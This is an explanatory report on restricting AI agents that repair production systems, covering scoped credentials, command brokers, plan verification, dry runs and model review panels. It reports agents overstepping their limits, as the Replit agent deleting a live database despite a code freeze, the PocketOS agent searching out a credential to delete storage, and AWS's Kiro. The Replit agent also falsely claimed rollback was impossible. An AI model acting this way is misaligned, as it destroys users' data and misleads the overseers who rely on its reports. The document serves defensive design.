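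Dai and colleagues also compared the method with four alternatives after tuning all five to escalate about 34% of decisions. The method's false remediation rate was 11.4%, against 13.8% to 14.8% for the others. This improvement of two to three percentage points is probably a fairer measure of what the method adds than the drop from 18.3% to 11.2%.

### Budgets, simulated operators and new faults

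The measured rate of 11.2% is above the 10% budget. With a 5% budget, the rate was 7.8% and the method escalated 48.2% of decisions. With a 20% budget, the rate was 16.2% and the method escalated 18.4%. Lowering the budget therefore lowers the rate but doesn't guarantee that it stays within the budget, and the overshoot was proportionally largest at the strictest budget. Dai and colleagues' bound allows for this because it adds terms for errors in the learned values and in the statistics. An operator who needs a rate below 10% would have to set a lower budget and then measure the result.

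The training decisions were also simulated. The actions really ran on Train Ticket, but a program imitating an imperfect operator chose them, picking at random a quarter of the time. Random choices are useful for training because they show what happens after an unsuitable repair. Real incident logs contain few such choices, so a company that trained the method on its own history would learn much less about the actions its engineers avoid.

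The 60-second success test is too short to catch a relapse like the one that would follow the shop's revert. The system also chooses actions from a fixed catalogue and checks them one at a time. With a generated plan, every step could pass the system's limits and the plan as a whole could still fail.

The bound on false remediation depends on the assumption that the training data cover the situations the system will meet, which Dai and colleagues call "unverifiable in practice". This assumption is least likely to hold for new faults, which are the main reason to generate plans. Dai and colleagues expect the five predictors to disagree sharply about a new fault and so trigger an escalation. That may often work, but all five learned from the same records, so they could agree on a wrong prediction. Dai and colleagues report no test on a type of fault left out of training.

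In tests on familiar faults, replacing 10% of the diagnoses with random ones raised the system's false remediation rate from 11.2% to 12.8%, compared with 20.6% for the runbook under the same conditions. Replacing 30% raised the system's rate to 15.1%. The limits on blast radius and irreversibility help because they can block a dangerous action even when the system has misunderstood the fault.

The shop's agent is in the worst position because the symptom matches no earlier incident. It should page an engineer and spend the next two minutes checking whether the payment service can still reach its database with the new settings. If the check points to the configuration change, reverting it is reasonable even if the chance of success is modest. The restart should wait for the engineer. Any sensible limit on irreversibility would rule out option C, but the agent could still use kubectl to carry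 it out because nothing outside the agent enforces that limit yet.

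## Limiting what the agent is able to do

The shop could add "never delete storage" to its agent's prompt, the written instructions that the model receives with every task. That would make a deletion less likely. But the model also bases its commands on other text, so it could still produce a deletion command, which would run because neither kubectl nor the storage system checks commands against the prompt.

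An agent that breaks such a ban once in 10,000 commands would still run about one forbidden command a month, given 250 investigations a month (the rate on Somarouthu's team) and an assumed 40 commands per investigation. Enforcing the ban requires a separate program that checks every command and gives the same answer whatever the model has concluded.

### Eleven warnings at Replit

On Replit's platform, people build software by describing it to an AI agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app there and had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the system. According to SaaStr, the agent received eleven warnings in capital letters and kept making changes. After some database queries came back empty, it ran destructive commands and deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies.

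The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. That was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data. As The Stack points out, Replit's quick-start guide already described the rollback feature.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that the agent had deleted production data, which he wrote was "Unacceptable and should never be possible" (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin's app used one database for both development and production, so an agent doing development work could write to live data. Replit began to separate development and production databases automatically, which would have made the deletion fail even if the agent had ignored every warning.

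Replit also announced a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking their code. SaaStr doubts that this mode enforces a code freeze. It would only if it removed the agent's write access and the agent couldn't switch it off.

### Separate identities for reading and writing

The broadest limit is to use separate identities for reading and for making changes. In Kubernetes, every kubectl command becomes a request to the API server, the program that handles all changes to the cluster's settings. The request carries credentials that identify the sender, and the API server rejects it unless one of the sender's roles permits it. The agent investigates under a read role, which lets it view logs and settings but not change them, while a separate component holds the write credentials.

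Bilal and colleagues further divide write permission into permission to propose a change and permission to execute it, so an agent can draft a new configuration without being able to apply it. Neither separation hinders an investigation much, because investigating consists almost entirely of reading. However, the read role should exclude stored passwords and keys, because an agent that can read a credential can also use it.

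The Kiro coding tool had no such separation in the AWS disruption of December 2025. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, citing the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. The engineers involved also did not need a second person's approval, which AWS normally required. One senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention".

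Amazon blames the access controls, not AI, and says a misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or a manual action. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. The event affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one region, and Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about it.

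The Financial Times also reported a second outage, involving another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

In both accounts of the December disruption, permissions were too broad, so the remedy is the same whoever was to blame. Kiro needed its own identity with fewer permissions than the engineer's, and deleting the environment should have required a second person's approval. AWS has since made peer review mandatory for production access. Kiro asks before acting by default, but this is a weaker safeguard than a restricted role because users configure which actions Kiro can take, while a role's limits apply whatever the tool's settings. According to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*, AWS previewed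 separate identities for individual agents in December 2026.

An agent without write access can still cause harm by giving bad advice. Amazon describes an incident on its retail website in which an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says its systems allowed the error to have a broader impact than it should have, so there should also be limits on what people can do when they carry out an agent's suggestions.

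### Permissions that cover one service and expire

A write identity can still reach far more than the incident requires. A Kubernetes role can limit access to one section of a cluster and, for many operations, to named objects. The shop could therefore let its agent change the payment service and its settings but not the product catalogue. The credential should expire when the incident closes, or after an hour if nobody closes it. The API server refuses requests that fall outside the role or carry an expired credential.

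The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a key that was long-lived and valid for the whole account, according to Railway (2026), the company that hosted the database. The Daily WTF recounts that the agent searched the code for a file containing a Railway key. A key that covered only the staging environment could not have deleted the live database, and a short-lived key might have expired before the agent found it. The agent could use any working credential within its reach, whether or not anyone had meant it to.

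Narrow scope can also block the right repair. If the payment service fails because of a DNS fault, an agent whose identity covers only the payment service can't fix it. The agent then has to request a wider credential or escalate, so keeping its mistakes inside one service delays the repair.

### Filters and typed actions

Roles are too coarse to separate good repairs from bad ones on the same service. In Kubernetes, restarting the payment service, changing its software version and shutting it down by reducing its copies to zero can all be "patch" requests to the same object, so a role that permits the restart also permits the shutdown.

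A command filter is a program between the agent and kubectl that compares each command with a list of patterns and passes or blocks it. It only works if the agent has no other route to the cluster, so the filter has to run outside the agent and hold the write credential itself.

Lists of forbidden commands are unreliable because different commands can have the same effect. The PocketOS agent deleted the storage volume with a web request sent through curl, a general-purpose tool. A filter that blocked only the delete command in Railway's command-line program would not have stopped that request. A list of permitted commands is safer because the filter blocks anything not on the list.

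With typed actions, the model returns the name of an action from a fixed list and its arguments, such as "restart service" and "payment", instead of command text. A separate program, called a broker, checks that the action exists and that every argument has an allowed value. For example, if the number of copies has to be between 2 and 10, the broker rejects a request for zero. If the request passes, the broker builds the command from a template and runs it with the write credential.

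Engineers can also build knowledge that the model lacks into a typed action. For example, an engineer who knows that another program re-applies the shop's central configuration file every ten minutes can write the "revert configuration" action so that it changes that file too. The model only has to choose the action and the version.

### Actions without an undo

The narrowest limit bans irreversible actions, even if they are otherwise permitted. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly proposes questions to ask about an agent's tools, including what damage they could do, whether that damage can be limited, and whether each damaging action can be undone. Engineers can record the answers in the list of typed actions, and the broker can refuse any action marked as irreversible.

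The service that carries out the action can enforce the ban more reliably, because its rule holds for every credential and every route. Before the PocketOS incident, Railway's web dashboard kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its API deleted them at once. Railway then extended the 48-hour window to the API. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway also recovered PocketOS's data. An agent that makes the same mistake now would still cause an outage, but the company would have two days to restore the volume.

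Vanlightly also argues that recovery should not depend on the agent that caused the damage, because the false belief that led to the damage may also spoil the repair. Lemkin would have lost the database if he had trusted the Replit agent's claim that rollback would not work.

### Three plans and a written policy

The shop can combine these limits in a short policy:

1. The agent may request five actions: revert a service's configuration to an earlier version, restart a service, drain one copy of a service, add one copy of a service, and restart a database.
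2. The target must be the failing service or a database that it uses.
3. An action on a component that stores data needs the on-call engineer's approval.
4. The broker refuses any action without a way back, even if an engineer approves it.
5. The write credential covers only what these five actions need, and expires after an hour.

The broker applies rules 1 to 4, and the API server enforces rule 5.

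| Plan | On the list? | Way back | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: revert the configuration | Yes | Apply the newer version again | Runs without approval |
| B: restart the payment database | Yes | Switch to the standby copy, but lose payments in progress | Needs approval |
| C: delete and recreate the storage | No | None for payments made since the last backup | Refused |

For plan A, the broker checks that the requested version is in the service's history, so the model can't introduce new settings labeled as a revert. The payment service stores no data of its own and the change is easy to reverse, so a failed attempt should do little harm. The broker therefore runs the plan immediately, without assessing whether it will restore payments.

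The shop has to decide in advance whether to allow the restart in Plan B. A strict reading of rule 4 would ban it, because nobody can recover the payments it interrupts. The shop accepts that loss because customers can usually pay again and the standby can take over if the database doesn't come back, but it still wants a person to decide whether the restart is worth the risk.

Plan C breaks rules 1 and 4. Rule 5 also blocks it, because none of the five actions requires permission to delete storage. Even if the agent obtained the write credential and sent the deletion directly through kubectl, the API server would refuse it. An engineer who wanted to delete the storage would have to do so under their own identity, rather than by approving a request from the agent.

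### A closed list for security incidents

Outsiders can mislead an agent by influencing some of the telemetry it reads, so limits on its actions must hold even when the model is mistaken. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for security teams designed on this assumption. The system groups alerts from monitored computers into incidents and asks a language model what to do about each one.

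The model can answer only with one of six "intents": block a network address, stop a running program, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user account, or run a script from a set of templates. It also supplies an argument, such as the address to block. A central manager, which is conventional software, checks that the intent is on the list and that the argument has the right form. The manager then builds the command and checks that the command uses only approved programs and contains no destructive patterns. A small program on the affected computer runs the command. The manager also caps the number of actions in each cycle and makes the system wait before repeating an action on the same target.

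Koutidis and colleagues tested this with three staged intrusions that produced 54 alerts. The model, which is fairly small at 14 billion parameters, proposed 41 actions. In the first intrusion, it proposed 36 blocks, all against the right address. In the second, it correctly chose to stop a program but took the target from the wrong field of the alert. The manager's check would have rejected this target because it was not a valid program number.

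In the third intrusion, the intruder misused a valid user account. The model proposed four times to block the intruder's address but never proposed disabling the account. Koutidis and colleagues count this as contained because blocking an address is on the list, but the block would have left the misused account active.

The manager's argument check can reject a malformed target but not a plausible wrong one. If the model generated a request to block the address of the shop's own payment service, the request would pass the check and cause an outage. The list also includes deleting a file, which a ban on irreversible steps would probably remove because deletion destroys evidence that quarantine would preserve.

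A separate filter screens text before the model acts on it. In tests, the filter caught 189 of 200 hostile inputs, while the model alone caught 50. The filter wrongly blocked one of 1,000 ordinary log lines. Because it missed 11 hostile inputs, the filter is not enough on its own. It also raised the median time for a call from 0.31 seconds to about 14 seconds. Koutidis and colleagues recommend the system for work where a person approves each action or a delay is acceptable.

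All 41 actions in the live test waited for manual approval and nobody ran any of them, so the test measured the quality of the proposals but not the effects of the repairs. Koutidis and colleagues note that the six intents are geared more towards containing an intrusion than repairing the damage. Installing a security update or rolling back a configuration would need a longer list of intents or a person's approval. The shop's plan A, the safest of its three, is therefore unavailable in their system.

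### Repairs that a short list leaves out

A short list of allowed actions makes testing far easier. The shop's policy allows its agent five actions in this incident, four on the payment service and one on the database. If we ignore the choice of copy or version, there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 possible three-step plans. At a minute each, a team could try them all on a test copy of the system in about two hours. At the same rate, trying every three-step plan from the full set of actions on Train Ticket would take about 226 years.

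But the list also excludes repairs that nobody foresaw. Suppose the shop's configuration change shortened the time limit on payment requests and set off a metastable failure, in which retries keep the database overloaded even after a revert. The right repair could be to turn away most payment requests for a few minutes, then let them back gradually. The shop's list has no such action, so the agent would have to escalate even if it had diagnosed the fault correctly. AWS engineers needed a similar repair in October 2025, when they limited incoming work to EC2.

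The shop can add actions to the list over time. The broker should record every request it refuses, and engineers should review those that a person later carried out successfully by hand. This review would probably lead them to add an action that limits incoming requests. But each addition increases the number of possible plans. A sixth action raises the number of three-step plans from 125 to 216. An action called "run any script" would remove the benefit of having a list, which is why the scripts in Koutidis and colleagues' system come from templates.

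The list of permitted actions should be only as long as the evidence that the agent uses its authority well can justify. In their survey, Bilal and colleagues found comparatively strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, and much less complete evidence for those that change configurations or act in a closed loop. That favours starting with a short list and accepting more escalations.

### Permitted actions that add up to an outage

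Even a short list of allowed actions permits harmful combinations. Suppose the payment service has two copies and the first returns more errors than the second. The agent drains the first, so the second receives twice as many requests, slows down and starts to return errors too. The agent then drains the second, and no copy is left to take payments. Both drain actions were on the list, had a valid target and were easy to undo.

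The policy needs a rule about the state an action leaves behind. For example, the broker could refuse to drain a copy unless enough healthy copies would remain to carry the current traffic. It would have to count the healthy copies immediately before each action. Kubernetes has a simpler version, called a disruption budget, which sets a minimum number of copies that must stay available. The API server applies this budget to requests to evict a copy, but not to requests to delete one directly. An agent whose role permits direct deletion can therefore go below the minimum.

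Adding capacity can cause an outage too. Suppose the payment database accepts 100 connections and each copy of the payment service opens 30. Three copies use 90 connections, but a fourth would bring the total needed to 120. Some of the fourth copy's requests would then fail, and it could also take connections that the other copies need when they reconnect. A rule that sets a minimum number of copies would not prevent this, because the limit is in the database that all the copies share.

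Vanlightly describes a similar real case. A user asked Google's Gemini command-line agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent treated it as successful and moved the files one by one to the nonexistent folder, which destroyed them. Most lists would permit creating a folder and moving a file. But the move was safe only if the previous step had worked, so the broker would have had to check for the folder before each move.

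Engineers can add a rule for each combination they foresee, but the broker in the shop still checks one request at a time. It would run the first step of a harmful plan before it could reject the second. To stop the plan before it changes anything, the broker needs all the steps in advance and a way to work out their combined effect.

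## Checking a plan before it runs

The shop can require its agent to submit a whole plan before any step runs. The broker then checks whether the plan is safe. The simplest checks take milliseconds and need only the text of a command, while the most demanding need an accurate model of the system. It makes sense to run the simplest first so that the agent can correct a malformed plan almost immediately. The table lists six checks, from simplest to most demanding, with examples from the shop.

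| Check | An error it catches | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax and arguments | A misspelled option | A well-formed command for the wrong service |
| Existence of the target | A restart of "payments" when the service is called "payment" | A restart of the wrong service, if that service exists |
| Dry run | A setting that Kubernetes would refuse | An accepted setting that makes payments slower |
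| Policy rules | Deleting the database's storage | A permitted restart that does nothing for the fault |
| Preconditions | Draining one copy while the other is down | A copy that crashes just after the check |
| Invariants | A second step that leaves no healthy copy | Damage to anything that no invariant mentions |

Unlike a precondition, an invariant must hold throughout the plan, so the broker must check it against the state that each step would produce.

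### Silent failures

Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured how well the checks that need the least computation work. Althoubi defined the correct result of each action in advance. A verifier, an ordinary program that always gives the same answer for the same input, then admits or refuses the action. If the action produces the correct result, the trial is a success. If the verifier refuses the action, or the action has no effect, the trial is a clean failure, because the agent finds out and can try again. If an admitted action produces the wrong result without raising an error, the trial is a silent failure, which is the dangerous outcome because the agent carries on as if the step had worked.

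Althoubi's experiment used 9,930 shell commands for 482 programs. A fifth were valid. The rest named a program that was not installed, had broken syntax, or used an option that did not exist. Checking only the syntax and whether the program existed caught half of the invalid commands and rejected no valid ones. These checks were certain to catch every error of those two kinds, because Althoubi had used the same two tests to label the commands.

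Also checking the options raised the share of invalid commands caught to 95.8%, but the verifier then rejected 10% of valid commands because it had failed to extract some real options from the programs' help texts. Ignoring one ambiguous kind of option cut false rejections to 7%. This change missed no further errors, but the test set contained no errors involving that kind of option. Althoubi recommends blocking a command only if it fails one of the two exact checks, and treating a suspicious option as a warning. The whole check took a median of 2.55 milliseconds.

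The other experiment applied 640 edits to Python files, many of which had changed slightly since the edits were written. Some edits gave the line numbers to replace, and others quoted the code to replace. The table shows the results for the files that had changed.

| How the program finds the place to edit | Correct edits | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |
| Exact quotation | 17.6% | 0% |
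| Approximate quotation | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Approximate quotation, refusing doubtful matches | 51% | 0.01% |

Line numbers failed so badly because moving the code by a single line sent the edit to the wrong place. Approximate matching did well on single edits, but it failed silently 39% of the time when an edit had several parts. Althoubi's own method, in the last row, failed silently once in 8,320 trials of all kinds.

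The table also shows a trade-off between how many actions a verifier admits and how many of those are safe. Althoubi defines "applicability" as the share of all actions that are both admitted and correct. Safety is the share of admitted actions that do not fail silently. A verifier that refuses every action is perfectly safe but useless, so Althoubi suggests setting a minimum level of safety and then admitting as many correct actions as possible. During an outage, each wrong refusal delays the repair while the agent tries again or escalates. That delay is usually acceptable for an action that could damage data, but less so for a harmless revert.

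The same distinction applies to option A. "Undo the last change" is like a line number, because it could undo the wrong change if another program has changed the configuration since the agent looked. "Replace version 42 with version 41" identifies the content, so the broker can refuse it if the current version is no longer 42.

These errors were artificial. Althoubi tried only 42 commands and 9 edits written by a real model, and all of them were valid, so the results don't show how often agents make such mistakes. A valid command can also be the wrong one. The web request that deleted PocketOS's database was well formed, and the volume it named existed.

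### What a dry run shows

A dry run has the system check a command without changing anything. According to Kubernetes (2019), the API server processes the request almost as usual. It fills in default values, validates the result and passes it through the admission controllers, which are programs that can alter or refuse a request. It then returns the object it would have stored. The server processes a dry run only if every admission controller involved is marked as causing no side effects.

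*KEP-576* (2018), the design document for Kubernetes' dry-run feature, describes the aim as seeing whether a request would have succeeded. Success here means that Kubernetes would accept the change. A dry run doesn't start any programs, so it can't show whether the payment service would work afterwards. If the shop's agent restores a configuration with an old database password, the dry run passes, but every new copy of the service then fails to connect to the database.

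Dry runs are also weak at checking plans with several steps. The API server stores nothing during a dry run, so it checks the second step against the current system, without the effects of the first. If the shop has set no disruption budget, a plan to drain both copies of the payment service passes, because the server checks each step separately. A dry run can also reject a plan that would work. If a plan creates a new section of the cluster and then puts a service in it, the second step fails because the section doesn't exist yet.

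Researchers who evaluate generated configurations often accept similar evidence. *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (2026) counts a model's fix as correct if the file is structurally valid and no longer triggers any scanner rule. That test is sensible for cleaning up files, but it would also pass the old password. *IaC-Guard-V* (2026) points out that code describing infrastructure has no test suite to run, and that security scanners may give inconsistent results. Whether a repair passes can therefore depend on which scanner the team uses.

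### Checks against the live system

*ARBITER* (Habibi and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes a repair system for Kubernetes that applies most of the checks in order. A set of rules or a language model proposes one of four actions: add a copy of a service, give it more processor time, move a copy to another server, or restore an earlier software image. The system restores the image named in its record of the change, which avoids the ambiguity of "the previous version".

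A validator first checks the proposal's format, then checks that the action is on the permitted list, that the target is not off limits, and that the change is small enough. One action may add at most one copy or a tenth of a processor. Just before execution, the system checks that the cluster has room in its quota, that the disruption budget allows moving a copy, and that not too many other repairs are already running.

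The validator enforced its rules reliably in the tests. It rejected all 11 deliberately bad inputs, including a request for 99 copies. It allowed 77 of 78 recorded proposals from language models and rejected one for three extra copies.

Many permitted actions would not help. In one test case, a busy program was slowing down a service on the same server. Under the system's own rules, the preferred action was to give the service more processor time. This is permitted, but it leaves the busy program on the same server as the service. Three language models given the same information all chose to move the service.

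Habibi and Leon-Garcia also tried that repair on a live cluster. The system waited until a spare copy was ready and the disruption budget allowed one removal, then moved the affected copy. It did this correctly in all five runs, so the invariant held. But the slowest 1% of requests took 112 seconds or more in the median run, compared with 103 seconds when Kubernetes only added copies. Those figures include the period before the repair, so they are a poor measure of its benefit. Still, the runs show that a repair can pass every safety check without an obvious improvement for users.

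Malik's network-repair system has a similar check for physical equipment. Before taking a device out of service, it verifies that the remaining devices can absorb the loss and that no other operation in progress would make the impact worse.

### Working out the combined effect

A verifier can catch a plan whose steps are harmless separately but harmful in combination by calculating the state after each step and using it as the starting point for the next. Engineers first write a contract for each action, stating what must be true before it and what will be true afterwards.

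Let n be the number of healthy copies of the payment service. Draining a copy requires n ≥ 2 and leaves n − 1. If the shop has two copies, the first drain leaves one, so the second drain's requirement fails. The verifier rejects the whole plan before either drain runs. The contract for adding a copy could also include the database's connection limit, as 30 × (n + 1) ≤ 100. The verifier would then block a fourth copy, but it can't enforce the limit unless someone includes it in the contract.

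*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of check for agents in general. A language model writes its plan in a small formal language that allows branches, such as "cancel the booking if it is less than 24 hours old". An automated prover then checks that every action meets its precondition, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path follows the policy. If a check fails, the model receives the specific error and can try again, up to eight times. A separate monitor checks each action again as the agent carries out the plan.

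On 207 tasks, mostly customer service for an airline and a shop, agents using this method broke none of the formal rules. They also completed more tasks than agents with other safeguards. The share they completed ranged from 9.3% to 90.4%, depending on the model and the type of task, so an agent can follow every formal rule and still fail most of its tasks.

Most of the reduction to zero violations came from the monitor rather than the prover. In a comparison on the airline tasks, adding the prover to a plain plan reduced violations from 13 to 10 with one model and from 27 to 24 with another, and the monitor eliminated the rest. By default the plan only guides the agent, which can still choose a different action. For repairs, it would be safer to let the broker execute exactly the plan it verified. The strict mode that He and colleagues offer does something similar.

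The record also depends on the rules. While auditing the results, He and colleagues corrected some of them and added missing ones. The proof also assumes that the contracts describe the actions accurately. If an action's result contradicts its contract, the system stops, but only after the action has run.

### Proving that a network change is safe

Formal verification works best where engineers have a precise model of the system. Networks suit it well because each router follows explicit forwarding rules. Bilal and colleagues note that network operators already have mature tools for checking whether a change would break reachability or violate a policy.

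Suppose routers A, B and C are all linked to each other, and the payment database is attached to C. A sends database traffic directly to C. B sends it to A because the link between B and C was out of service until recently. The link between A and C now needs maintenance, so the agent proposes that A send its database traffic to B.

The verifier follows the traffic from each router under the proposed rules. From A, it goes to B, which sends it back to A. The verifier has reached A twice, so it reports a loop and rejects the plan. The agent then adds a second change, in which B sends database traffic to C. The verifier starts again:

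- From A: A → B → C → database
- From B: B → C → database
- From C: C → database

No path visits a router twice, so there are no loops. Every path ends at the database, so no router has lost access to it. A real verifier has to repeat these checks for every destination. IPv4 alone has more than four billion addresses, so the verifier groups packets that the rules treat alike.

The order of the two changes also matters. If A switches first, packets circulate between A and B until B switches. If B switches first, both routers briefly send traffic directly to C, which is safe. The verifier therefore needs to check each intermediate state as well as the final one. Bilal and colleagues see the main challenge as deploying a change without temporary violations, rather than finding a good new configuration.

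Unlike a test with sample traffic, the proof covers every path in the model, but the model may be wrong. If it shows the link between B and C as working when the link is still down, the new rules will lose all the traffic from A and B despite a valid proof. The verifier also checks only the properties that engineers have stated, in this case "no loops" and "every path reaches the database." The plan could pass both checks and still lose packets if the combined traffic is 14 gigabits a second and the link between B and C can carry only 10. It would also pass if the new route bypassed a firewall between A and C that database traffic was supposed to go through.

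A payment service is much harder to model than three routers. Its behaviour after a restart depends on its code, its data and the load at the time, so a verifier can check how many copies of the service will remain but can't prove that customers will be able to pay.

### Abstaining when predictions disagree

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, try to judge whether an action will help. Their method plans the recovery from a cyberattack one action at a time. They call an action hallucinated if it does not reduce the expected time left until recovery:

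E[Tₜ₊₁ | a₀, …, aₜ] ≥ E[Tₜ | a₀, …, aₜ₋₁].

Here Tₜ is the time remaining at step t if all later actions are the best available, and aₜ is the action in question. Patching a nonexistent vulnerability and shutting down a component unrelated to the attack are both hallucinated actions. The definition depends on what counts as recovery. If the shop's only test for recovery were whether new payments worked, deleting the database's storage might count as progress.

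Nobody knows these expected times during an incident, so the method uses disagreement as a warning sign. A language model proposes several candidate actions and predicts the time remaining after each one. The method then calculates a consistency score:

λ = exp(−(β/N) Σ (Tⁱ − T̄)²).

N is the number of candidates, Tⁱ is the prediction for candidate i, T̄ is the average prediction, and β controls how quickly disagreement lowers the score. Identical predictions score 1, and widely spread ones score close to 0. If the score is above a threshold, the method picks the candidate with the shortest predicted time. Otherwise it abstains and seeks feedback on that candidate, for example from an expert. It then adds the feedback to the prompt and generates new candidates.

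Hammar and colleagues used three candidates and a strict setting of 0.9 for both β and the threshold. Predictions of 10, 11 and 12 score 0.55, and 10, 10 and 11 score only 0.82. If the predictions are whole numbers, the method acts only when all three are the same. But it compares the predicted times without checking whether the actions conflict, and a model that makes the same wrong prediction for all three candidates gets a perfect score.

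Hammar and colleagues collected 100 sets of candidates from which the method would have picked a hallucinated action. At least 96 of these sets scored no higher than the threshold. This guarantees that a new hallucinated choice has at most a 5% chance of getting through, if it comes independently from the same distribution as those 100.

The 5% refers to the share of hallucinated choices that get through, not the share of executed actions that are hallucinated. Suppose 300 of 1,000 choices are hallucinated and 15 of them get through. If the method also accepts 420 of the 700 good choices, about 3% of the executed actions are hallucinated. If it accepts only 70 good ones, about 18% are. The guarantee also covers only a single check, but the method keeps generating candidates until a set passes. Feedback changes what the model proposes, so later sets may not resemble the 100 examples, and a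 new kind of fault may not resemble them at all.

In tests on 25 incidents from four public datasets, the method needed an average of 12.0 actions to recover. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of three larger models used without the method, needed 16.2. Removing abstention raised the rate of hallucinated actions from 2% to 6%. The method triggered an average of 2.24 feedback requests, about half of which were unnecessary.

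These results are measured in actions rather than minutes, so they exclude time spent waiting for feedback. Hammar and colleagues also wrote the correct recovery plans by hand. In the tests, the feedback explained why an action would or would not work, which engineers often don't know during an outage. The method is probably best suited to its intended role of advising a security operator.

### Agreement among models

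The shop could also ask two other models to review each plan and run it only if both approve. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of bad plans. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of bad plans. If they always make the same errors, the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed, and both still miss 10%.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for the cases in between:

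share that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two reviewers each miss 10% of bad plans, the share they both miss is 1% + 9% × ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. In tests on true and false statements, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.25 between the answers of two models. If the reviewers' errors were correlated that strongly, both would miss the same 3.25% of bad plans, more than three times the 1% expected if their errors were independent.

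Choosing models from different families helps little. In one set of measurements, based on the models' internal activity, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the same activity it rose slightly. The reviewers' accuracy mattered more. But better models also tend to share more errors, as Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a study of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses.

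Adding reviewers has limited value for the same reason. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models whether one sentence followed from another, and found that their votes carried as much information as about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. The study counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, and some of the questions were ambiguous, so the figures for repair plans could be quite different.

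Some errors are common to every available model. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 17, or 5.2% of the total. No vote among those models could have produced the right answer to these problems. A statistical estimate based on how often pairs of models failed together predicted only 2.1%. A few of the 17 may be mistakes in the answer key, but measuring pairs of reviewers can still understate how often a whole panel fails.

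Requiring agreement also blocks good plans. If each of the shop's two reviewers wrongly rejects 10% of good plans, and their errors are independent, requiring both to approve blocks 19% of good plans. Malik's system runs fixed safety checks on every plan and also requires several model calls to agree on critical decisions, but Malik doesn't report how much the agreement requirement contributes.

Gorbett and colleagues propose a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask each reviewer about a statement and its opposite, for example that the revert will leave payments working and that it will leave them broken. If both reviewers accept both statements, they share at least one error. The test can't detect reviewers that are consistently wrong.

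In the shop, both reviewers might approve the revert only because of when the configuration changed, so their agreement would add little to the agent's original guess. The two-minute connection check is more useful because it provides new evidence. Simulating the repair's effects on dependent services also provides evidence, and *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) requires this step before a generated repair runs.

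## Rehearsing the plan on a copy of the system

A rehearsal runs a plan, or an imitation of it, where it can't harm customers, and measures the result. It can reveal effects that nobody wrote into a contract or an invariant. Suppose the shop's refunds page also uses the payment database, but no rule mentions this. A verifier would miss the connection, but restarting the database in a copy of the shop would visibly break the copy's refunds page.

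### Four kinds of copy

How much a rehearsal reveals depends on the copy. Engineers use four main kinds:

| Copy | Main cost | Data | Load | Timing | Outside services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full staging copy | A second set of servers | Usually test data | Test traffic | Close to live if hardware and load match | Stand-ins, or the supplier's test version |
| Scaled-down replica | A few machines, or one | A snapshot or sample | A small fraction | Different bottlenecks | Stand-ins |
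| Simulator fed with recorded telemetry | Building and calibrating a model | None | Recorded before the repair | Only the delays in the model | Recorded behaviour |
| Isolated sandbox | A spare process or machine | The real input, such as a new configuration | None | Only what happens during the trial | Cut off |

A replica or simulator that models a particular live system is often called a digital twin.

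A full staging copy seems the most faithful, but it is hard to keep that way. The ride-hailing company Uber says that such a copy drifts from the live system unless engineers keep the two in sync, and that teams also test unfinished code on it, so a rehearsal can fail because of somebody else's bug. Uber also describes sending copies of live requests to the program under test and answering its outgoing calls with prepared responses. In the shop, that would give a copy of the payment service realistic traffic without charging anyone twice.

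Replicas need less hardware when they run in containers, isolated environments that share one machine. Gao, Li and Hammar (2026), in *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning*, built such a replica of a five-server network. After a simulated cyberattack, a language model proposed recovery commands, the replica ran them, and the planner rejected any that didn't work. The method recovered the network in about 90% of runs, compared with 50% to 65% for two earlier methods based on language models, one of which had no such rehearsal. The reported recovery times exclude planning and rehearsal, and each failed rehearsal requires resetting the replica and generating new commands.

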